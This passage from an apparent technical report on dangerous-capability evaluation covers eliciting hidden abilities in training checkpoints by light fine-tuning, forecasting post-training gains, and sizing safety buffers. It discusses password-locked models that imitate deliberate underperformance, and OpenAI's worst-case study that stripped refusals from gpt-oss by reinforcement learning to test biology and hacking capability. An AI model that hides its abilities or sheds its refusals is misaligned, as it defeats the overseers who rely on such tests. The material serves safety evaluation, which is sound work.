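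Chang and colleagues found that the same reinforcement learning added more to later checkpoints of Olmo 3. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured this effect in small models, with 5 million to 1 billion weights, trained on records of human chess games. They fine-tuned the models on examples of reasoning and applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Within the range they tested, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added a roughly fixed amount to a given model's score, and that amount was larger for models with more pre-training. A language model with a billion weights, trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text, showed the same pattern.

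As total compute grew, the best share to spend on reinforcement learning also rose, from 5% to 32% for the chess model with 20 million weights, because extra pre-training helped less and less. These models are tiny, and chess moves are easy to check. But if frontier models behave similarly, the gain from post-training measured on a developer's last model will understate the gain for a stronger checkpoint, even with no extra reinforcement learning.

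## Light fine-tuning of a checkpoint before testing it

A developer can get part of the gain from post-training early by briefly fine-tuning a copy of the checkpoint to follow instructions, answer in the expected form and use tools, and then testing that copy. In the invented hacking test, this raised the score from 20% to 45%. The new score is an estimate of elicited capability, the best score the checkpoint can reach within a stated budget.

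The procedure has seven steps:

1. Copy the checkpoint, so that the main training run can continue unchanged.
2. Choose a small set of practice tasks that teach instruction following, answer format and tool use.
3. Check that the practice tasks do not overlap with the test tasks.
4. Train the copy briefly on the practice tasks.
5. Connect the copy to a scaffold.
6. Run it on a separate set of development tasks, read the failures and repair the ones that are cheap to repair.
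7. Run the held-out test.

If the learning rate is still high, the tester can start from an average of several recent checkpoints instead of a single one.

### Choosing the practice tasks

The practice set should include every answer format that the test uses, because a model that can supply a fact in one format often can't supply it in another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* tracked individual facts through training. Once a model could supply a fact in some other format, it could also supply it by the expected time in 72% of cases for multiple choice, 50% for open questions and 32% for sentence completion. Practice on multiple-choice questions alone may therefore do little for a test that asks for written answers.

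For tool use, the practice set needs whole transcripts, in which a model reads a task, writes a command, receives the output and decides what to do next. Training should count errors only on the text the model has to write. If the copy were also trained to predict the tools' output, it would get better at inventing output, a fault base models already have. The transcripts should also use the same command format as the scaffold in the final test.

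Practice tasks can be too close to the test or too far from it. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents learn from experience in business tasks, has 24 groups of ten tasks, five for practice and five for testing. Each group shares a business setting. Its practice tasks each involve some of the setting's rules, and its test tasks combine those rules in new ways. An agent could improve by reusing a template if the practice tasks demonstrated the test procedure, while researchers could learn nothing about the agent from a lack of improvement if the practice tasks were unrelated to the test. A tester could apply the same principle to hacking by having the model practise single skills, such as reading a log file or running a scanner, and keeping the tasks that combine them for the test.

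Ready-made practice sets often differ too much from the test. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, point out that the training data supplied with MMLU consist mostly of reading-comprehension questions. They also fine-tuned the same small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections of worked reasoning, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16% depending on the collection. A poor result with one practice set is therefore weak evidence that a checkpoint lacks an ability. A tester should try several sets and keep the one that gives the best results on the development tasks.

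Testers need more than a search for identical text to find practice tasks that are too close to the test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning in different words. It used the full text of each task because a summary could hide a shared detail. This check covers only the practice set. The checkpoint may also have seen test questions in pre-training, and outsiders usually can't find out. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) complain in *Position* that most developers publish no figures on the overlap between their training and test data.

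### Training the copy

The tester can update all of the copy's weights or train a low-rank adapter, which leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small correction to them. Each weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W has about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the tester trains 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many. The tester can remove the adapter afterwards or keep a different one for each test.

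An adapter is probably enough if the checkpoint already has the ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* closed 95% of the gap to full fine-tuning by training at most tens of thousands of weights. The share closed rose along an S-shaped curve as more weights were trained, so a tester can train adapters of several sizes and see whether the score has levelled off. Teaching a new ability takes more trainable weights. *Bits That Count* estimates how much information a given number of trainable weights can absorb from data, and uses that limit to predict when adapters will do worse than full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning clearly beats a large adapter, the practice set may be teaching the copy new material.

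Published experiments are only a loose guide to how large the practice set should be. Wang and Heckel used 1,000 examples, and Sun and Dredze used 6,000 per task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 100,000 for one test and 600,000 for another, which is probably too many to count as light fine-tuning.

### Longer pre-training and damage from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also damage a model, and one study found that the damage grows as pre-training goes on. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, instruction-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B in the same way, choosing the best learning rate for each. Later checkpoints were always better before tuning, but after tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pre-training did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following than the one with 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on several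 standard benchmarks. It performed at the level of a checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens.

All of these checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, which could have affected the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models of 15 to 90 million weights from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and let the learning rate fall to zero in each run. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, and the noise worsened predictions more in models that had trained longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also worsened predictions more in those models.

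A simplified network with two linear layers shows how this can happen. The network learns features of the data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If it then receives noise, learning one more feature of strength σ changes its error by about

2dγ²σ − σ²

where γ is the size of the noise and d is the number of dimensions in the data. The σ² is the error that the new feature removes, and 2dγ²σ is the error that comes from noise in the weights that store it. Suppose 2dγ² is 0.1. A feature of strength 0.5 removes 0.25 of error and costs 0.05. A weak feature of strength 0.05 removes 0.0025 and costs 0.005, so the network would have done better without it.

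A lower fine-tuning learning rate reduces the damage, but the copy may then learn too little from the practice tasks. Testers should try several rates and check that the copy hasn't lost abilities the checkpoint had. One warning sign can be a clearly negative excess description length, the measure of how much carries over from fine-tuning to new questions. Donoway and colleagues show that this measure should not be negative on average if training is going well, so such a value suggests that fine-tuning has made the model's predictions worse.

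The effect is small compared with the gains that Sun and Dredze got from fine-tuning checkpoints of the same model. Springer and colleagues did not find the decline in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Frontier models train on many more tokens, but they are also much larger, so it is hard to say whether the decline affects them. The main danger is that a tester who sees the score after fine-tuning fall slightly from one checkpoint to the next may think the model has become less capable, when it has only become easier for fine-tuning to damage.

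### Reading the failures

A tester next runs the copy, with its scaffold, on the development tasks and reads the transcripts to separate failures that are easy to fix from real limits on ability. The easy ones include refusals, badly formatted commands, waiting for a human to confirm each step, and insisting that it has no internet access when it has a browser. A line in the prompt, a change to the scaffold or a few more practice examples will usually fix these.

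Trade-offs are harder to classify. A copy that checks every step may run out of tokens on long tasks, but if the tester trains it to check less, it may make more mistakes on short ones. An early checkpoint with a short input limit has a similar problem, because the scaffold has to summarise or delete old command output to make room, and on some tasks it will delete a line the copy needs later. The tester can tune these settings on the development tasks but should not adjust them task by task during the held-out test.

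Testers who don't decide before the held-out test which failures will count can push the score toward the result they want. They can lower it by calling every failure real or raise it by repairing the copy until it passes. If the copy scores much higher on the development tasks than on the test, the repairs probably fit only the tasks the tester had seen. The tester can also check for faults in the procedure by running it on an older model whose abilities are well known and seeing whether that model does much worse than it should.

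### Few-shot prompting and short reinforcement learning

Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples in the prompt and doesn't change the weights. It takes minutes to set up, can't damage the model and is unlikely to teach it the subject, so it is a sensible first test for short questions. It works less well for agents, because two or three transcripts of tool use can fill the 8,192 tokens that Olmo 3 could take in for most of its training, leaving no room for the task. METR put an example of agent behaviour in the GPT-4 base model's prompt, and the model still succeeded on only 5% of its tasks.

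Short reinforcement learning does not need demonstrations, but it needs a way to score the model's attempts. Wang and Heckel designed a version for base models that needs only one question with a known answer. The first stage trains the model on that question until it has learned the form of the task. The second stage trains it on the test questions themselves, without the answers. The software samples 32 attempts at each question, treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that agree with it. If 14 attempts give the answer 42, 10 give 40 and the rest give various other answers, the model learns to answer 42. This improves the score when the most common answer is right, but otherwise the model gives the same wrong answer more often.

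The first stage matters when the task is unfamiliar. On a test of diagnosing hospital patients, a small Qwen model that skipped it learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. All its attempts then agreed, so it received nearly perfect rewards, but it scored only 25%. With both stages, the base models did much better than before. Gemma-3-1B improved from 21.9%, worse than guessing, to 42.3%, and two Qwen3 models did about as well as human doctors.

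Wang and Heckel compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with versions that other researchers had post-trained for reasoning. The post-trained versions led by an average of 27 points in their developers' published scores. After Wang and Heckel gave every model the same two-stage training, the lead almost disappeared. They conclude that much of the reported gain from reasoning training came from familiarity with the task.

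That conclusion goes too far. The method is itself a few hundred updates of reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that one short run can match another. Some of the lead also disappeared because the post-trained models got worse. On MATH500, a Llama base model rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, while its post-trained version fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. Answers were also limited to 3,072 tokens, so the results don't cover training that teaches a model to reason for 100,000 tokens. The method is still useful to testers, who could have raised that Llama base model's score by about 40 points with one solved example.

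Because the models were trained on the test questions, Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting. They trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves, and the scores were nearly equal. They did not repeat the check on AIME, which has far fewer questions. There, a model was trained on each question about 20 times, since there were 60 questions and 300 updates of 4 questions each.

On GSM8K, the method took about a fifth as long as fine-tuning on a large practice set. It doesn't suit every test, because it relies on finding the most common answer, and two working programs or two workable plans for an attack rarely match word for word. For those tasks, a tester needs demonstrations or a reliable way to check each attempt.

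Giving every model the same practice also makes different tests agree more closely. Among the open models that Wang and Heckel tested, the correlation between rankings on two mathematics benchmarks with different formats rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, used ordinary fine-tuning for the same purpose across 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They recommend testing a model as it is to judge whether it is ready for use, and after fine-tuning to judge what it could achieve.

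### Recovering abilities that researchers had hidden

To find out how well fine-tuning brings out an ability, researchers need a model that certainly has the ability but doesn't show it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 7 billion weights to answer well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The password was an ordinary sentence placed before and after the problem. The training also included many wrong passwords, so that no other sentence would unlock the model. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password, and used the score with the password as the ceiling.

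The four main tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering MMLU questions. On the first three, which need long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than 4. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a complete answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise. A practice set should therefore contain worked answers where possible.

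Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the others. For example, training on programming problems improved mathematics even when each subject had its own password, although results on MMLU varied by subject. This gives some support for training a checkpoint on harmless tasks before testing it for dangerous abilities.

Demonstrations from a weaker model worked less well. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B did better than Llama 7B but often fell far short of the ceiling, however many demonstrations they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 had this weakness, because the company had fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Any developer testing a checkpoint of its most capable model yet is likely to face the same problem. Good demonstrations also failed when the model couldn't imitate them well, as with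 the explanations of mistakes in code.

Reinforcement learning can help when demonstrations are poor but a tester can recognise a good answer. In one method, the locked model attempted 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated this 50 times. This training recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes. In mathematics, a model locked to imitate the very weak Pythia-1B produced so few correct answers that it had little to learn from. A little fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations often helped reinforcement learning reach a high score in fewer steps, so a tester with poor demonstrations can use both.

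Locking a finished model may hide its abilities only superficially. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained tiny models on an artificial task with the lock in place from the start, and these needed two to four times as much data to unlock.

Because password-locked models imitate deliberate underperformance, Greenblatt and colleagues caution that their results are less informative about models that fail for other reasons. A locked model has just been trained to give excellent answers, whereas a base checkpoint may never have answered such a question in the required form. Unlocking a model with one demonstration is therefore close to the best case, and a checkpoint will probably need more. Testers can still use locked models to check a planned fine-tuning procedure, by locking a copy of an existing model and seeing whether the procedure unlocks it. Hofstätter and colleagues later used password-locked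 models this way to compare elicitation techniques in *The Elicitation Game*.

### Telling eliciting from teaching

A higher score after fine-tuning does not show whether the checkpoint already had the ability or learned it from the practice set. Giving the same fine-tuning to a much weaker checkpoint, such as one from the first tenth of pre-training, can help distinguish the two. In the invented example, the later checkpoint rose from 20% to 45%. If the early one rises only from 2% to 5%, the practice set does little for a weak model, so most of the later checkpoint's 25-point gain must depend on what it learned in pre-training. If the early one rises from 2% to 25%, the practice set accounts for most of the gain. The tester should then check whether the practice set overlaps with the test, or whether an attacker could obtain the same data.

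Sun and Dredze made this comparison in an experiment they ran for another purpose. The same fine-tuning raised a checkpoint's score by 0.06 at update 1,000 and by 0.30 at update 505,000. Most of the later gain therefore depended on pre-training.

The comparison can mislead in two ways. First, a weak checkpoint may gain only because it has learned the answer format. If the test has four options and the early checkpoint rises from 0% to 25%, it has probably only learned to name an option, so the tester should compare scores above chance. Second, a weak checkpoint may have more ability than it appears to. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that fine-tuning revealed accuracy on MMLU in much smaller models than scores without fine-tuning had suggested. The early checkpoint should therefore be weak enough that it almost certainly lacks the skill.

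Conversely, the later checkpoint may learn faster. Before fine-tuning, it may have been unable to write a certain kind of exploit but known enough about programming to learn how from 500 examples that the early checkpoint could not learn from. Fine-tuning would then seem to have elicited an existing skill, although it had taught a new one. The comparison shows only that the practice set was not enough by itself to teach the skill.

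As another control, a tester can fine-tune a second copy on practice tasks with the same formats and tools but an unrelated subject. If it gains nearly as much as the first copy, the subject matter of the first practice set contributed little. A tester can also fine-tune on demonstrations that contain no good answers. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on the weak model's answers, scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so a small gain after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the demonstrations taught the model anything.

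The speed of learning is another clue to what the copy has learned. Donoway and colleagues show that learning a format lowers the model's loss on the correct answers early in training, separately from the drop that comes from gaining an ability. If the loss falls over the first few examples and then levels off while accuracy remains at chance, the copy has learned the format but not the ability. The tester can see this in the training log without another run.

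### Fine-tuning a finished model for the worst case

Before releasing its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI made an unusually thorough attempt to raise dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning, because anyone could fine-tune the models after release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the study. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They started from a nearly finished checkpoint of the larger model, removed its refusals with a short run of reinforcement learning, and then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity with suitable tools.

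The cybersecurity part used the same division of tasks as the checkpoint procedure. The researchers trained on 264 easier hacking challenges, used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also blocked web pages containing solutions and saw no cheating.

Scores on many of the biology tests rose substantially, mostly because the model no longer refused and had learned to use a browser. In cybersecurity, the improvement on professional challenges was small enough to be due to chance, and no version completed any of the more realistic network exercises without hints. Other methods, including fine-tuning on successful transcripts from a stronger model, added no more than four points. The fine-tuned models did worse than OpenAI's o3 on nearly all of the company's own tests. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that neither version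 reached High, the capability threshold below Critical, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

The two results differ because the model had different weaknesses in the two fields. It already complied with every request in the hacking tests, so removing refusals made no difference there. A browser didn't help much either, because the model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts and found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Most of its failures came from weak general skills. It managed time badly, had trouble with tools and gave up too early. It had already been trained extensively in these skills, and more practice on hacking did not improve them much.

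Wallace and colleagues list reasons why they may have missed the true maximum, including small practice sets and simple scaffolds. But they also compared their fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open models they had not fine-tuned, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

A base checkpoint should gain more from light fine-tuning than gpt-oss did in cybersecurity, because it has had no training in using tools or following instructions. But if extensive post-training left gpt-oss with bad time management, a few thousand practice examples are unlikely to fix that problem in a checkpoint. Testing after light fine-tuning also misses skills that long reinforcement learning will add later. When Chang and colleagues post-trained the last of their Olmo 3 checkpoints, about four-fifths of the total gain came from the reinforcement learning that followed fine-tuning.

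## Predicting the finished model's score from a checkpoint

A lightly fine-tuned checkpoint still lacks whatever the remaining months of training will add, so developers have to forecast those gains. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for companies behind the frontier, asks developers to work out how scores on dangerous-capability tests grow with training compute or elicitation effort. Developers can base a forecast on how weaker checkpoints respond to fine-tuning, how much post-training improved the previous model, or how post-training changed that model's weights or outputs.

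### Extrapolating from fine-tuned checkpoints

A score at chance gives a forecaster no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got around this by fine-tuning checkpoints on the task itself. On a hard task, accuracy stays at chance until the model predicts ordinary text well enough, and then starts to rise. Fine-tuning makes the rise start in weaker models, and more fine-tuning examples make it start earlier still. The researchers described this with a bent line:

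accuracy = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's error in predicting pre-training text, which falls as training goes on. B is the accuracy from guessing, A is a slope, and E is the error at which the ability appears. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k·(log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are fitted constants. Suppose the ability appears at an error of 2.2 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, 2.1 after 1,000 and 2.0 after 100. Each tenfold cut in examples lowers E by 0.1. A model that sees only ten examples, in its prompt, should therefore show the ability at an error of about 1.9.

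Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to 3-billion-weight OpenLLaMA checkpoints that scored at or near chance, and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion weights. They counted a forecast as correct if it came within 0.1 nats (a unit of prediction error) of the point where the ability appeared, and the forecasts for all four tasks did. They then left out the stronger checkpoints to see how early the method worked. On MMLU, it could forecast the ability from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show it. The figure was 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times for judging whether sentences are grammatical and 1.9 times for common-sense questions.

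A tolerance of 0.1 nats is loose for large models. Snell and colleagues also forecast when LLaMA 2 models would start to solve APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which even the 70-billion-weight version scored close to zero. They predicted this would happen at an error 0.15 nats below that model's, which they estimated would take about 325 billion weights (range 250 to 500 billion). They could not check this forecast. But if 0.15 nats separates two models that differ almost fivefold in size, a forecast that counts as correct under the 0.1-nat tolerance can still misjudge the compute needed by a large amount.

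The method assumes that models with the same prediction error have the same abilities. Snell and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail for models trained differently, for example by distillation, and that fine-tuning on one task may help less with agent tasks, which combine many skills. *EvoLM* (2025) also casts doubt on the compute multiples, because it found that checkpoints taken 20 and 40 billion tokens into a longer run did worse than models trained for only that many tokens in total.

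The forecast is also for a base model with a few examples in its prompt. Post-training may bring out the ability in a weaker base model than the forecast implies, so the scores after fine-tuning are a better guide to the finished model. If a checkpoint scores above chance after fine-tuning on a dangerous task, the developer should expect the finished model to score above chance too.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports more precise predictions of timing in small models. Its method uses an internal change known to precede a particular ability, and forecasts that the ability will appear after about 1.19 times as much training. The true time fell within the predicted range in 39 of 40 runs. But the method needs a known precursor, and the paper does not establish that it works for frontier models.

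### Carrying over the previous model's gain

Suppose a developer's last base model scored 30% on a test and the finished version scored 60%. A checkpoint of its next model scores 75%. Adding the same 30 points would predict a score of 105% for the finished model, which is impossible.

Odds avoid this problem. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), where p is the score. Post-training raised the old model's odds from 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, to 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which is a factor of 3.5. The new checkpoint's odds are 0.75/0.25, or 3. Multiplying by 3.5 gives 10.5, and 10.5/11.5 is about 91%. This is the same as adding the change in log-odds:

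ln(1.5) − ln(0.43) = 1.25, and ln(3) + 1.25 = 2.35, which converts back to 91%.

The calculation assumes that post-training multiplies the odds by the same factor for both models. That factor may be too low if the new checkpoint is stronger, because reinforcement learning tends to improve models more when they have had more pre-training, as Shen and colleagues found with their chess models.

The prediction also requires a base score that measures ability. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3 base model scored 4.4% on GSM8K in one set of tests and its finished version scored 93.3%, so post-training multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 300. A strong model that scores 4.4% on school mathematics is almost certainly failing because of the test's format. Lightly fine-tuning both the old and the new checkpoint before scoring them would remove much of this distortion.

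A developer who correctly predicts the finished model's average score still won't know which tasks it will solve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared 18 post-training runs on two base models with 1.5 billion weights each, using competition problems that the base models rarely solved. Separate runs on the same base model mostly raised scores on the same problems, but between the two base models, the gains on individual problems had a correlation of only 0.25. Post-training may therefore not make the same hacking tasks solvable in a developer's next model as it did in the last one.

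### Transferring the effects of earlier post-training

A tester can also build an approximation of the finished model and test that. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, did this by combining the outputs of three models. For each possible next token, they multiplied the large base model's probability by the factor by which post-training had changed a small model's probability:

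p(token) ∝ p(large base) × p(small finished) / p(small base)

Suppose a question asks where a treaty was signed. The large base model gives the right city a probability of 30%, a wrong city 10%, and the year, which doesn't answer the question, 60%. In the small model, post-training raised each city's probability from 20% to 45% and cut the year's from 60% to 10%. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these relative changes gives 0.3 × 2.25 = 0.675 for the right city, 0.1 × 2.25 = 0.225 for the wrong one and 0.6 × 0.167 = 0.1 for the year. The result combines the small model's tendency to answer the question with the large model's knowledge of the answer.

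Across three model families, this emulation improved factual accuracy nearly 70% as much as replacing the small finished model with the large one did. It improved helpfulness less.

Other researchers have since applied the idea to reasoning. *RAST* (2025) found that base models could predict more than 95% of the tokens in answers from versions trained with reinforcement learning, so the adjustment matters for only a few of them. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) transferred the output changes from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights to an ordinary model with 32 billion. The larger model's performance rose by a relative 21.5%, which would raise a score of 40% to about 49%.

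If the old and new models have the same architecture, a tester can transfer the weight changes instead:

new finished weights ≈ new base weights + (old finished weights − old base weights)

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried this on checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on 220,000 mathematics examples and added the resulting weight change to the others. The checkpoint from the end of mid-training scored 65.5% on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 75.5% when they fine-tuned it directly. Borrowed weight changes gave these results:

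| Source of the weight change | Score of the final checkpoint with the change added |
|---|---|
| 300,000 updates into pre-training | 19.6% |
| 600,000 updates into pre-training | 17.3% |
| End of pre-training | 70.3% |
| Midway through mid-training | 77.1% |

The method assumes that fine-tuning would change both models' weights in much the same way. Lin and colleagues found that it works best when the two models are linearly connected, meaning that models on a straight line between their weights also perform well. It failed when the weight change came from much earlier in training. The resulting model scored 19.6% because the transfer had failed, not because the checkpoint was bad at mathematics. When the researchers fine-tuned that model, it reached 78.6%, higher than direct fine-tuning had achieved. A tester should also fine-tune the resulting model before trusting a low score. A high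 score is useful even if the forecast is wrong, because someone with both sets of weights could get at least that score from the checkpoint.

### Rankings and scores

Much of the recent research tries to predict which base model will be best after post-training, not what score it will reach. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) started with transcripts in which strong agents had repaired software. They reran the software's tests after each change to find the step at which the repair first worked. They then gave base models the transcript up to that step and measured the probability each model assigned to the successful action. Across ten open models, the ranking by this probability had a correlation of 0.96 with the finished models' ranking on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. For HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, the correlation was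 −0.39.

This could help with dangerous agent tasks, on which base models nearly always score zero because they can't operate the tools. But it needs a successful transcript, which may not exist if no model can yet do the task. For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead asked base models to pick the better of two answers. The results correlated at about 0.9 with the finished models' scores.

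A forecast can rank the finished models well and still predict their scores with large errors. Yu and colleagues found linear correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 on a version of the software test with more programming languages. With a correlation of 0.85, a straight-line forecast has a typical error of √(1 − 0.85²), or 53%, of the standard deviation of the finished models' scores. If that standard deviation is 15 points, the typical error is about 8 points.

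Rankings are also less reliable among checkpoints from a single run. In *No Second Run* (2026), a report on training a model with 30 billion weights, the developers lightly fine-tuned 23 checkpoints on the same data. The rank correlation between scores before and after fine-tuning was 0.80 for the 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.44 for the 10 later ones. Over the later group, the base score rose by only 1.2 points, while the fine-tuned score, measured on a different set of tests, rose by 3.3. The developers did not repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds, so some of the changes in rank may be noise.

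Models with similar scores before reinforcement learning can score very differently after it. In *RL Starts before RL* (2026), two versions of a model scored 24.2% and 24.9% on AIME 2024. After the same reinforcement learning, the first scored 57.7% and the second 47.4%. The first had already learned from a stronger model's feedback on its answers, which had not raised its score at the time. A forecast based only on the starting scores would have been nearly the same for both versions, so it would have missed at least one result by about 5 points or more.

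### Forecast errors for Llama 3.1

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*, published scores for the base and finished versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and for the Llama 3.1 base model with Llama 3's weight changes added. From these one can calculate how far each forecast would have missed, on 11 tests at two model sizes. The table gives five of the 22 comparisons and the average error over all of them:

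| Test and model size | Log-odds forecast | Weight-change forecast | Llama 3, finished | Llama 3.1, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC), 8B | 83.8 | 82.8 | 82.1 | 83.7 |
| Short programs (HumanEval), 70B | 80.1 | 78.7 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), 70B | 79.9 | 92.3 | 93.3 | 95.4 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH), 8B | 29.5 | 28.9 | 27.6 | 49.7 |
| Tool use (API-Bank), 8B | 48.2 | 51.9 | 48.9 | 82.1 |
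| Average error, all 22 | 9.3 | 5.9 | 6.0 | – |

Neither method meaningfully beat the simplest forecast, that Llama 3.1 would score the same as Llama 3, which had an average error of 6.0 points. Cao and colleagues emphasize that the 70-billion-weight model with borrowed weight changes reached about 95% of the real Llama 3.1's performance, but the finished Llama 3 had also reached 95%. Adding percentage points gave an average error of 8.4 points, slightly better than using log-odds. It never predicted an impossible score such as 105%, because the two base models had similar scores on most tests.

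The direction of the errors is more worrying than their average size. Whenever either method in the table missed by more than 10 points, it underestimated the score. Most of these misses were in mathematics and tool use. Cao and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.1 had more thorough post-training than Llama 3, which neither method could take into account.

### When post-training changes

The first reasoning models brought a larger change of this kind. A forecast of o1's score based on GPT-4o's post-training would have been too low because it would have left out reasoning training.

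Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, measured how accurate forecasts remain when methods change, using thousands of open models. They used an S-shaped curve to estimate, for each level of pre-training compute, the score that 98% of post-trained models fall below. They then checked the curve against models released later. On four of six tests, the share of later models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of 98%. A developer could use such a curve to estimate roughly the highest score a checkpoint is likely to reach after post-training, whatever it scores now.

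Newer models kept scoring above the curve on the hardest problems in MATH. In a related estimate based on model size, the score a model with 13 billion weights could reach rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. Some of that rise may have come from better pre-training, but it still shows that an old curve predicts scores poorly in a subject where methods are improving quickly.

A developer that plans to change its post-training can first test the new method on a small scale. It can train a small model with the new method and transfer the output changes to the checkpoint, or give a copy of the checkpoint a short version of the planned training. Duan's results support the second option. The gains from one existing run predicted which problems a new run on the same base model would improve, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.34 for the two base models. When all the signals available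 before training were combined, the correlations were only 0.33 and 0.17. A short run will still miss abilities that appear only after long training, so the developer should allow for the predicted score being too low.

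## Safety buffers between the evaluation trigger and the capability threshold

To allow for errors in its tests and forecasts, a developer can set its evaluation trigger, the test result at which it starts to act, below the capability threshold. The distance between the two is the safety buffer, usually expressed as a multiple of effective compute. With a 6x buffer, a model that just reaches the trigger would need six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold.

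Anthropic adopted a buffer of this size in 2023 because it thought it might overshoot a threshold it meant to stay below. The risk arises because models come in discrete sizes, testing them partway through training takes effort, and a serious test can be slow, since it will probably require fine-tuning.

### The buffer rule

A buffer must be large enough to cover the capability a model gains between one test and the next, what it gains while the developer runs a test and judges the result, and any capability that the test failed to bring out.

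The required size follows from the worst case. Suppose a test finds the model just below the trigger, so training continues. Effective compute grows by a factor of i before the next test begins. That test sets off the trigger, but effective compute grows by another factor of d before the developer has the result and stops the run. Suppose also that the tests understate the model by a factor of m, meaning that its real ability matches that of a model with m times as much effective compute. When training stops, the model's real ability is then i × d × m times the trigger level. To keep it from passing the threshold, the buffer B must be at least that large:

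B ≥ i × d × m

The interval i runs from the start of one test to the start of the next. If the developer instead measures it from the end of a test, the model also grows by a factor of d during that earlier test, and the buffer must be at least i × d² × m.

The right size for the buffer m depends on the threat. For a thief who steals the checkpoint, m is the elicitation gap at the thief's budget. For the finished model, m must also include the capability that later post-training will add before the next test.

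### Anthropic's 2023 figures

Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It set a larger, sixfold buffer so that training could safely continue during a test. After a fourfold increase between tests, this buffer leaves room for a further 1.5-fold increase during the test. In the worst case, this growth uses up the whole buffer and leaves no margin for abilities the test misses.

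If the capability threshold is 60 units of effective compute and the trigger is 10, a test at 9.9 units does not set off the trigger. The next test begins at 39.6 units, and by the time the company acts on the result, the model has reached 59.4. The buffer has kept the model below the threshold, but by only 0.6 units.

Now suppose the developer's full post-training is worth a tenfold increase in training compute, roughly what METR's experiment with GPT-4 implied, and light fine-tuning before the test recovers a factor of 2. The test then understates the finished model by a factor of 5, so the buffer must be at least 4 × 1.5 × 5 = 30. With a buffer of only 6, a model that tests at 9.9 units could already reach the equivalent of 49.5 after full post-training. That figure would rise to 198 by the next test and 297 by the time the company acts, almost five times the threshold.

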